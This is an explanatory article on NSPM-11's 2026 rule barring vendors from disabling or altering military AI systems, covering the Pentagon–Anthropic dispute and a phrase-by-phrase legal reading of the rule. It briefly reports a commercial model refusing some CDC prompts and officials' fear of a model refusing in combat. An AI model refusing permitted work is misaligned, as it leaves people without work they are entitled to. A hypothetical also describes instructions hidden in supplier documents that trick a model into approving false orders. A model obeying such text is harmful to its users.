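# The NSPM-11 rule against vendors disabling or changing military AI models

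## How the US military came to depend on commercial AI models

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) is a directive on artificial intelligence that President Donald Trump signed on June 5, 2026. It covers the "national security enterprise", meaning the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025), the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. One paragraph orders these agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump signed the memorandum three months after a public break between the department and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

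### Models, weights and safeguards

Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, write code or, when connected to other software, carry out whole tasks with little supervision. The most capable models at any given time are called *frontier models*. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), uses "frontier AI companies" for the firms that lead development of the most advanced AI.

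Training produces a very long list of numbers, the *weights*, which for practical purposes are the model. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it without the developer's involvement. But nobody can read the weights like a rulebook. As Anthropic told a federal court in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a model produces its answers by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same question may get different answers, and some answers are wrong but confidently worded.

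Developers try to control how their models behave and are used in three ways. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described how these work for Claude in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which researchers call *alignment*, and this training leads the model to decline some requests. Anthropic also runs filters and monitors around the commercial model that detect, in real time, activity it considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Finally, customers agree to a usage policy that prohibits using Claude for certain purposes. A customer who ignores the policy breaks a contract, but the policy has no technical effect on the model.

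The Pentagon got a looser version of all this. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers and made less prone to refuse requests involving classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. Claude Gov's monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The usage policy for military work had fewer restrictions too. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and it still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits and no direct view of how the department used the model, the US District Court found. The clauses that later caused so much trouble were, in other words, only clauses. (A trained model can still refuse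 a request, whatever the contract allows, and Pentagon officials worried about that as well.)

The different versions of Claude are easy to confuse. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts, and government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly against Anthropic. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it and outside partners to fix the problem.

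### Who stands between the developer and the soldier

The military used Claude mostly through other companies. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis company and long-standing defense contractor, jointly announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's AI platform. The platform ran on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's grade for cloud systems that hold classified information up to Secret.

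An analyst who put a question to Claude on such a system was using one company's model inside a second company's software on a third company's machines, all within a network that the government controls. Palantir was the prime contractor and dealt with the department, while Anthropic supplied Palantir. The companies running the platforms agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so its limits applied to the Pentagon indirectly. Anthropic's part in deployment ended when it handed over the model. Cloud providers and the department then tested each new version before anyone could use it in operations.

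"The vendor" can mean any of these firms. The company that trained a model may have no access to the machines it runs on, and the owner of those machines may have no influence over how the model behaves.

### Four agreements and one classified model

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it began supporting the military in June 2024 and was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's security agency granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the usage restrictions were in place.

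The larger contracts came in the summer of 2025. In June the Pentagon's AI office gave OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. DefenseScoop reported that it was an "other transaction", a form of contract exempt from many of the usual procurement rules. A month later the office gave Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Anthropic's two-year agreement began with finding uses for Claude in the department, with a prototype service to follow.

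Although the Pentagon formally had four suppliers on equal terms, it had only one for its most sensitive work. Until early 2026, Claude was the only frontier model authorized for classified settings, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), published in Fortune. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, attributed this partly to salesmanship. He said Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, while its rivals had been slower to send engineers to work alongside customers.

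Anthropic's rivals had an easier start on unclassified networks. On December 9, 2025, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a platform for all service members, civilian staff and contractors. Its first model was Google's Gemini, and Lawfare noted that the platform could handle controlled unclassified information. xAI's Grok and a version of ChatGPT followed in early 2026. Anthropic had been discussing joining the platform since the fall, and the dispute began in those talks.

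### The demand for "any lawful use"

Michael took over the department's AI work in August 2025 and started reading Anthropic's contracts, some of which dated from the Biden administration. He thought the terms were too restrictive. According to his account, published in The Republic, he spent three months presenting scenarios to the company. Anthropic offered an exception for a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States 90 seconds to respond, and another for a swarm of drones. Michael concluded that exceptions were not enough because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years, and the Pentagon began to insist on a general term covering all lawful uses.

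Anthropic describes a slightly different sequence in its complaint, saying that the demand came up in the GenAI.mil talks and then spread to every present and future deployment of Claude. In both accounts, the dispute began in the second half of 2025, well before newspapers reported it.

Hegseth turned the demand into policy on January 9, 2026, in a memorandum setting out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. He also wanted new models on military systems within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered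 program managers to build systems from replaceable components, so that another company could take over a part without the original contractor's help. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, in a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth dismissed AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

In early January, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Afterward, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude, and the question alarmed Michael. Anthropic called it routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael said on a podcast that he then asked himself what would happen if the software went down, or "some refusal happened", in the next such fight. He took the problem to Hegseth and described it as "a whoa moment for the whole leadership".

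There is little evidence that Anthropic meant to interfere. The government's record does not show what the Anthropic executive was questioning, or that the company did anything to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that he had no objection to it. But Michael's worry applies even if Anthropic was not hostile, because a military with a single authorized model on its classified systems has a problem if that model becomes unavailable for any reason. "I want all of them," he said of the developers, "because I need redundancy."

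### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the negotiations. It kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that weapons that select and engage targets without any human involvement might prove critical to national defense, but that today's models are not reliable enough to run them. Anthropic had never trained or tested Claude for that use. It offered to work with the department on making such systems more reliable, but Amodei said the department had not accepted.

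Amodei's argument about surveillance depended less on what models can do today. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI makes it possible to assemble them into a picture of any person's life, automatically and for everyone. He thought that where this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. He added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and that to his knowledge neither limit had so far hindered the armed forces' use of Claude.

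The Pentagon's main answer was that a company that adds its own policies to existing laws and regulations is making a decision that belongs to elected government. Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write regulations, Michael told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*. He said he wanted guardrails "tuned for military applications", but that a company could not sell AI to the Department of War and then not let it "do Department of War things".

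His colleague Sean Parnell, the department's chief spokesman, wrote in a post that the military did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or for autonomous weapons without human involvement. The Associated Press quoted the post in *Anthropic CEO says it 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

The Pentagon and Anthropic do not seem to have meant the same thing by "mass surveillance". Parnell meant something the law already forbids. Amodei's concerns included bulk analysis of data that the government may lawfully buy, and Michael complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people". There was a similar gap on weapons. Michael's examples of what he needed included a laser that shoots down drones over a sleeping base without waiting for a human, which is hard to reconcile with Parnell's denial.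 In both cases, the two sides disagreed over uses that are lawful, or that the Pentagon would consider lawful, but for which Anthropic still did not want its model used.

The offer of exceptions did not help either. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The US District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself. Still, an official thinking about 90-second missile warnings understandably disliked the idea of having to call for permission.

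### The ultimatum and the orders of February and March 2026

By mid-February the Pentagon was pressing all four developers for "all lawful purposes" terms and considering cutting Anthropic off, Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

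Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a *supply-chain risk*, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since they treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and its product as essential to it. He refused on February 26 and promised that Anthropic would help with the transition if the department chose another supplier.

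Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. that Friday, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. He also barred anyone who does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic", and wrote that the company's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

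Within hours OpenAI had a deal for classified work. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports that OpenAI said the contract respected its own guardrails, including a ban on mass domestic surveillance. The following day the United States and Israel struck Iran, and the US military kept using Claude in the war, including to help identify targets.

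Hegseth signed the formal designations a few days later, on March 3, under two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems when there is a risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert them. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is a procurement law with its own procedure for court review. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the letter he received was much narrower than Hegseth's post and covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He also promised to keep supplying the military at nominal cost for as long as the transition took and the government allowed.

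Michael explained the reasons for the designation in a four-page memo on March 2. He argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. The department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". On the podcast, he imagined a rogue developer who would "poison the model", or train it to hallucinate on purpose.

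The suspicion of sabotage is open to question because Michael was still negotiating with Amodei after the designation was signed. On the morning of March 4, he emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Appeals judges in Washington later gave a simpler explanation in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy published in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, writing that the impetus was Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses by contract. Anthropic sued on March 9, and the courts have since split. The Washington judges declined in April to suspend one designation, and a California judge struck down the other in August.

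### What NSPM-11 is

By the time Trump signed NSPM-11, the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is meant to make the use of multiple vendors permanent. In its opening section, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and promised a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict".

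- **Adoption:** agencies are to bring the most advanced models to national security staff without delay and clear away unnecessary barriers.
- **Adaptation:** they are to fit commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers to their own needs, and may build their own where commercial products will not do.
- **Assurance:** they are to make sure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, test them rigorously, and keep companies and adversaries from disabling or altering them. This is section 2(c), which contains the rule on vendors.
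- **Accountability:** they may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

Under NSPM-11, Hegseth had 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and a classified annex was due in the same period. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing to bring in models from several vendors quickly.

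NSPM-11 also rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Joe Biden signed in October 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House accuses the Biden memorandum of loading AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and of fostering dependence on single vendors. The second charge is doubtful. Claude reached classified systems under Biden, but it remained the only frontier model there through the first year of Trump's second term, and Michael attributed this to how the companies sold their products. NSM-25 was also not hostile to military AI. Its full title, given in the policy database AGORA's entry *National Security Memorandum on AI*, includes "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Fulfill National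 Security Objectives".

Two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, assessed the new memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that the government is among the largest customers of a technology it did not design and "cannot easily walk away from". Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon under Biden, thought the memorandum continued NSM-25 more than it changed it, particularly in keeping humans in the chain of command responsible for what AI does. He expected the provisions on the government's rights in its contracts with AI companies to get most of the attention, and wrote that their "obvious subtext" was the dispute with Anthropic.

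## What the rule says, phrase by phrase

Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 has three sentences. The first and third concern the general quality, testing and security of the AI that agencies adopt. The second sentence is the rule on vendors, and law firms that have summarized it for clients already disagree about what it forbids.

Under the White House text, agencies must use "contractual clauses or other means" to make sure that no "commercial entity or adversary" has certain powers over AI systems. The test is whether a company or adversary "possesses the capability" to "prevent use of" a system, to "disable or degrade" it, or to "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The rule covers systems "that our men and women depend on for their missions".

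### Who has to obey

Trump addressed the memorandum to 15 officials, from the secretary of state to the national cyber director, and to no companies. The "national security enterprise", which must carry out the rule, includes the military, the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that uses national security systems or "otherwise serve[s] a national security role". The term could cover much of the federal government, but it covers nobody outside it.

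A presidential memorandum is an instruction to people who work for the president, and it binds them because he heads the executive branch. A later president can cancel it, as Trump canceled NSM-25 in one line of NSPM-11. A president can command a private company only if a law gives him the power. Such laws exist, including the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use on Anthropic in February, but Trump cited none of them in section 2(c).

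Much of the press reported the rule as if it bound companies directly. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* reported that the directive "bars any company" from disabling, degrading or modifying a system without approval, and that an AI company therefore cannot pull a deployed model on its own. Stan's *Trump signs NSPM-11 to rush AI into military, block China* (2026), on the same site, described a ban on "vendor kill switches", a phrase that is not in the memorandum. Chen's *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* (2026), in Engadget, said the memo "prevents companies from altering AI models". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, came closer, describing instructions to agency heads to adapt their policies and contracts.

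A vendor that switched off a military model would not be violating NSPM-11, though it might be breaking its contract. If the contract had no clause against switching the model off, and the agency had done nothing else to prevent it, the agency would have failed to carry out the president's order. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that the memorandum guides officials who negotiate contracts, "but it depends on the contract you write."

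Section 7 requires agencies to carry out the memorandum "consistent with applicable law" and within the funds Congress provides, so section 2(c) gives them no new power over companies. Section 7 also says that the memorandum creates no right that a party could enforce in court against the United States "or any other person". A vendor therefore cannot use the memorandum to sue an agency over excessive demands under section 2(c), and neither can a soldier whose model fails because the agency did not ask enough of the vendor. No one can use it to sue the vendor either. Section 7 does not change any rights the parties have under contracts and statutes.

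### "Possesses the capability"

Trump told agencies to make sure that vendors are unable to disable military AI, which is a much wider demand than stopping them from doing so. An agency falls short if a company could shut down a system, even if the company never has and has promised never to. This fits Michael's worry after the Venezuela raid about what a vendor might do in the next operation.

The only method Trump named is a contract clause, and a clause does not remove a capability. A company that promises not to use its administrator password still has the password. One way around this is to read "capability" as including legal entitlement, so that a vendor that has signed away its right to suspend a service no longer has the capability to do so. The other is to use "other means", such as running the model on machines the vendor cannot reach. The second fits the word "ensure" better,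 but a promise is much cheaper, and agencies in a hurry to install new models will be tempted to settle for one.

The phrase "commercial entity" adds to the difficulty because it covers more than the company that trained the model. When the Pentagon used Claude through Palantir's software on Amazon's servers, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon were all commercial entities. Amazon could presumably have stopped the model by shutting down the servers. The Pentagon is unlikely to stop renting computing from private companies, but an agency that does so can hardly comply with the rule if it is read literally.

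Section 2(c) requires *controllability*, which section 6 defines as the ability to watch how a system runs and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed". The definition does not specify who should have that ability. In a commentary with Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen takes the new standard to mean that a system must be "severable the moment it goes wrong". If he is right, section 2(c) calls for an off switch but forbids vendors to control it, which leaves that control to the government.

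Section 6 defines *steerability* as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives, but this definition also leaves out who does the steering. Nguyen names the commander, describing systems "steerable to the commander's intent". But much of a model's internal behavior comes from training, and the developer of a commercial model does most of that training before the commander sees the model.

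### The four verbs

The rule does not define the four acts it forbids, but their ordinary meanings are different enough to be useful. Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to translate intercepted messages. The vendor *prevents use* if it cancels the analysts' accounts, because they can no longer reach the model even though it works as well as before. The vendor *disables* the model by making it stop running, for instance by deleting the weights. It *degrades* the model by making translations arrive late or with more mistakes. It *modifies* the model by replacing it with a different version, which may well translate better.

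So a modification can be an improvement, while the other three acts leave the analysts worse off. This is probably why only modification has a threshold ("materially") and an exception for approved changes, since an agency will want to be able to accept a newer model.

The categories overlap. A new version that is better at Arabic and worse at Farsi modifies the system for everyone and degrades it for people who work in Farsi. Section 6 offers one clue to the meaning of "degrade". It defines "AI incident response", a term that appears nowhere else in the public memorandum, to cover recovery from "intentional or unintentional performance degradation". If "degrade" has the same sense in section 2(c), it means making a system perform worse, and a vendor can do that by accident.

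*Reliability*, another term from section 6, also helps a little in judging what counts as degradation. A reliable system can perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". If an agency has written down how fast and accurate its model must be, it can measure degradation against those requirements. Otherwise, even a slight slowdown might count.

### What government approval excuses

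The hardest question about the sentence is which verbs the phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" applies to. The phrase comes directly after "materially modify". On a strict reading, it applies only to that verb, so an agency may approve a modification, but no vendor may have the capability to block, disable or degrade a system, even with the government's consent. On a more permissive reading, it applies to all four verbs, so any of the four acts is allowed with the government's consent.

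Lawyers have a rule of thumb for each reading. Under the "last antecedent" rule, a qualifying phrase applies only to the words just before it. Under the "series-qualifier" rule, a phrase at the end of a list of parallel items applies to the whole list. The position of the phrase favors the strict reading, because a drafter who wanted it to cover the whole list could easily have put it at the end of the sentence. Its purpose favors the other reading, because it is hard to see why Trump would forbid an agency to let its cloud provider take a hacked model offline.

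Professional readers treat the exception differently. Nguyen applies it to disabling and degrading as well as modifying. He also sums up the demand as no "kill switches", although on his reading a vendor could keep one that the government had approved. Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?*, written for government contractors, keeps the verbs and the exception in their original order and so keeps the ambiguity. Crowell & Moring quote the sentence only as far as "materially modify", which leaves out the exception. Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) also omits the exception, telling contractors that companies must not be able to disable, degrade, modify or "otherwise" control the AI. A client relying on that summary might conclude that a vendor could never patch its own product.

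The White House more likely meant the permissive reading, since its own summary of the memorandum uses it. Even under that reading, asking for permission may not be enough. The rule is about capability, so a vendor that asks first but is able to update the system without approval still has the prohibited capability. Literal compliance would require a technical lock, such as a system that rejects any update without a government signature.

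An agency might want to give a vendor standing permission to shut down a model that hackers have taken over. It can do so only if consent excuses all four acts. On the strict reading it does not, so the agency's own staff would have to be ready to shut the model down at any hour.

### "Materially", "depend on" and the missing approver

A vendor needs approval only for material changes, and the memorandum gives no test for materiality. The vendor could call a change material if it alters the model's weights, while the agency could call it material if it alters the answers users get. These tests can conflict. A rewritten filter leaves the weights unchanged but may block a category of requests that the agency makes every day. Since Trump's stated aim was to protect people on missions, the effect on their work is the more sensible test, though it is harder to apply in advance because someone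 has to run the changed system to find out.

Notice, too, that "materially" applies only to "modify". Nothing in the text excuses a small degradation.

"Depend on" is just as vague. A targeting cell that plans every strike with a model surely depends on it, and an office trying one out for a month probably does not. Most use is somewhere in between. GenAI.mil is open to the whole department, so many of its users must be drafting emails they could write themselves. Trump's policy is also to buy from several vendors, and if a unit can switch from one model to another in an afternoon, a vendor can argue that it depends on neither. The agency would answer that the work still stops for the afternoon, which could be far too long in combat.

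The "Federal Government" approver could be a contracting officer, the program manager, the commander whose troops use the system, or the head of the agency. The memorandum contains no procedure, standard or deadline for approving a change to a model. It is more specific about waivers that let agencies keep working with a company that has repeatedly gone against the policy. Agency heads must report those waivers personally, in writing, within 30 days.

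The phrase requires both "knowledge and approval", so a vendor that sends a notice and gets no reply has met only half the condition. It is unclear whether an agency can approve a whole class of changes in advance, such as all security patches. If it cannot, the volume of requests could make it very hard to meet Hegseth's goal of installing new models within 30 days of release.

Ward & Berry consider the rule much harder to reconcile with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, than with tightly controlled commercial products. This seems right only if "an AI system" means the model in general, and the memorandum doesn't define the term. If it means the copy that an agency has installed, a stranger who alters another copy doesn't change the agency's system. The agency would then have to worry mainly about software that fetches new versions automatically.

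### The White House's shorter version

The White House issued a *Fact Sheet* summarizing the memorandum for the press on the day Trump signed it. The *Fact Sheet* says agencies must ensure that "no entity, commercial or otherwise, can disable, degrade, or modify" a system that American warfighters depend on "without prior approval".

This shorter version changes the rule in several ways. Without "materially", every change needs approval, even correcting a typo in a menu. The list no longer includes preventing use, so a vendor could arguably lock analysts out of a working model without breaking the rule. The exception now comes at the end of the sentence, where it naturally covers all the verbs. Approval must also be "prior", which rules out an emergency fix that the government accepts the next morning. The memorandum's wording leaves a little room for such a fix.

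Two of the changes affect who is involved. "No entity, commercial or otherwise" covers universities, charities that maintain free software, and allied governments, which "commercial entity or adversary" leaves out. Read literally, it also covers other US agencies. But "warfighters" is narrower than "our men and women", which can include a civilian analyst at an intelligence agency.

The press release may also explain the mistaken news reports. The Next Web's sentence about warfighters and prior approval follows the release closely, but leaves out the departments and agencies that must ensure the rule is followed. Where the release and the memorandum conflict, officials have to follow the memorandum, because the release is not an order. But a contracting officer could easily copy the release's simpler sentence into a contract, and a vendor that signed it would be promising the government more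 than the memorandum calls for.

### Where the missing definitions could come from

Section 6 defines 11 terms, but none of the rule's key words: "capability", "commercial entity", "adversary", "disable", "degrade", "materially", "depend" or "approval". Trump left room for others to fill these gaps. He gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for the government's most sensitive computer systems, until September 3, 2026 to issue a policy on AI in those systems. The classified annex was due the same day, and standard methods for testing AI were due a month later. Ward & Berry expect the policy and the annex to resolve some of the tensions they describe. No public version of the policy seems to have appeared by early December, and the public will not see the annex.

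Contracts could also define these words, and a contract needs clear definitions more than a policy does. The procurement scholar Tillipman (2026) wrote in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, "An aspirational policy position can tolerate ambiguity—a contract clause cannot." She was criticizing a different document, a draft clause on data protection from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies. The draft depended on the phrase "government usage context", which the GSA had not defined. A contractor would have had to interpret the phrase every day, inside its own systems, long before any court could rule on it.

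Tillipman proposed a test, and two months later the GSA issued its final clause. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes a new definition that closely resembles her test. It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. So agencies can fix this kind of gap quickly when they want to. They could do the same for "materially" by listing the changes that need approval or by limiting how far speed and accuracy may fall.

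### A filter that slows a model by a fifth

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on these choices. An Army logistics office uses a commercial model to check 500 requests for spare parts an hour. The vendor hosts the model and maintains a filter around it. The vendor learns that attackers are hiding instructions in suppliers' documents to trick models like this one into approving false orders, so it improves the filter overnight without telling the Army. The new filter catches the trick, and the answers to honest requests stay the same, but the extra checking cuts the rate to 400 an hour.

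The vendor has not violated NSPM-11, because the memorandum does not bind it. Whether the Army has complied depends on which reading of the rule one adopts. The table also shows the results if the Army had agreed to the update beforehand, and if the filter had caused no slowdown.

| Reading | Slower, Army not asked | Slower, Army approved | No slowdown, Army not asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval excuses only modification | Army falls short | Army falls short | Depends on "materially" |
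| Approval excuses all four acts | Army falls short | Army complies | Depends on "materially" |
| Press release wording | Army falls short | Army complies | Army falls short |

Under the strict reading, the Army could study the update, decide that safety is worth 100 requests an hour, and still fail to comply with the rule, because a company was able to slow down the Army's system. The Army could comply by taking the update from the vendor and installing it on its own machines, so that the government itself slowed the system. Having Amazon install it would not help, since Amazon is also a commercial entity.

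The vendor might reply that it never touched the "AI system", only a filter next to it. Section 6 gives this some support because it lists models and the security measures for them as separate layers of AI technology. But the rule is about what happens to the system, and the system got slower. Calling a slowdown of a fifth immaterial doesn't help the vendor either, because "materially" does not apply to "degrade". A better argument is that the office did not depend on the model. If clerks can clear the backlog by hand before the trucks leave, the rule may not apply to this system.

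Section 2(c) has no exception for emergencies. Suppose the vendor does ask, and the Army takes three weeks to find the right official and test the filter. During that time, the model keeps approving false orders that the vendor already knows how to stop.

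## How the rule reaches companies through contracts

The vendor in the spare-parts example would have to follow section 2(c) only if the Army wrote it into the contract and the vendor signed. But in section 3(b) of NSPM-11, Trump gave agencies a threat to use against uncooperative companies.

### The order to terminate

Under section 3(b), officials must end contracts with companies that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. Hegseth decides for the military's systems, the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies', and other agency heads for the national security systems they run. They must use this power "to the maximum extent permissible by law".

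A pattern already implies repetition, so a company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern" must have done quite a lot. One unapproved update should not be enough. But the official doesn't have to find that the company broke a contract, only that its conduct is at odds with section 2. Since section 2 gives orders to agencies, it is not obvious how a company can act against it. A vendor that secretly changed a deployed model three times would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether a vendor qualifies if it openly refuses, in three negotiations, to sign a clause against switching off its model, because it has done nothing to any system. Crowell & Moring describe the targets as companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products", and by that description a negotiating position would be enough.

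The accountability paragraph of Section 2 also rules out AI that embeds ideological bias or serves censorship or unlawful surveillance. Ward & Berry advise contractors to treat those provisions as "live termination risks". A company could therefore lose a contract over how its model answers political questions, even if it never disabled or changed the model after delivery.

The wording also leaves unclear which contracts Hegseth must end. Section 3(b) identifies the responsible officials by referring to categories of computer systems in a federal information-security law. Hegseth's category is systems holding information whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on the department's mission, which probably excludes a chatbot that drafts travel memos. If the reference to systems limits which contracts are covered, he must end only the company's contracts for systems in that category.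 If it only identifies the responsible official, he must end all of the company's contracts with the department.

### What a termination costs

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases, distinguishes two kinds of contract termination. An agency may end a contract *for convenience* whenever that is in the government's interest, even if the company has met all its obligations. The agency pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not the profit the company expected on the remaining work.

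Termination *for default*, called "for cause" in commercial purchases, applies when a company has failed to perform. The agency owes nothing for work it has not accepted, and it can charge the company for the extra cost of a replacement. It also records the termination in a database that other agencies check before they award contracts.

Suppose an agency has accepted and paid for $4 million of work on a $10 million contract for an AI service. If the agency terminates the contract for convenience, the company keeps the $4 million and might recover another $300,000 for winding down. If the agency terminates it for default, the company gets no winding-down costs. And if a replacement vendor then charges $8 million for the remaining $6 million of work, the agency can claim the $2 million difference, which leaves the company with $2 million and a default on its record.

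An agency can terminate a contract for default only if the company has breached it. If the contract doesn't mention updates, updating the model is not a default, and Trump's memorandum to Hegseth doesn't change that. If the agency terminates for default anyway, the company can challenge the decision, and if it wins, the law treats the termination as one for convenience. So when a contract doesn't include section 2(c)'s terms, the agency can usually terminate only for convenience. This is fairly safe for the agency, since courts rarely overturn such a termination unless the government acted in bad faith or clearly abused its discretion.

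The payout would hardly matter to a large developer, which would worry more about losing the government as a customer. A supply-chain risk designation is harsher because it can also shut a company out of future work. But if an agency ends a contract to punish a vendor that might cut off its model, the military loses access to the model anyway, and the more it depends on the model, the more that loss hurts.

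### Subcontractors and waivers

Section 3(b) extends to contracts under which an offending company works as a subcontractor. The government has no contract with a subcontractor, so it cannot terminate the subcontract itself, but it can end the main contract or press the prime contractor to find another supplier. This matters for AI because the military used Claude mostly through Palantir, which could lose its own contract over something Anthropic did.

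A prime contractor in that position will want protection. Ward & Berry expect "tougher representations, flow-down terms, audit rights, and diligence requests" throughout the supply chain. A *flow-down* term is one that a prime contractor must copy into its subcontracts. Such terms are probably the main way section 2(c) will reach developers that never deal directly with the Pentagon. The prime contractor promises the agency that nobody can disable the model, and because the developer's actions could break that promise, it demands the same promise from the developer.

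Agency heads may grant waivers for a defined period of up to one year when they need the relationship with a company to protect national security. The examples in section 3(b) include operational needs, testing, sharing intelligence about threats and other "mission-critical applications", so an agency that depends on a model should qualify easily. The memorandum doesn't say whether a waiver can be renewed. An agency head who grants one must notify the president's assistants for national security and for science and technology within 30 days, but doesn't need their approval. Even so, agency heads would probably be reluctant to explain to the White House every year why they still need a company that the president wanted removed.

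### Contracts signed before June 2026

NSPM-11 did not change existing contracts when Trump signed it. Under the FAR's standard terms for commercial products and services, both sides must agree in writing to any change. An agency that wants to add section 2(c) to an existing contract can offer the company something in return, make it a condition of the next order or renewal, or threaten to terminate the contract. If the company still refuses, the old terms apply until the contract ends.

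Most of the important agreements predate NSPM-11. The Pentagon announced its deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for AI on classified networks on May 1, five weeks before the memorandum. The companies agreed to deploy their technology there "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). That phrase covers what the military may do with a model, but it doesn't obviously stop a company from updating the model or taking it offline.

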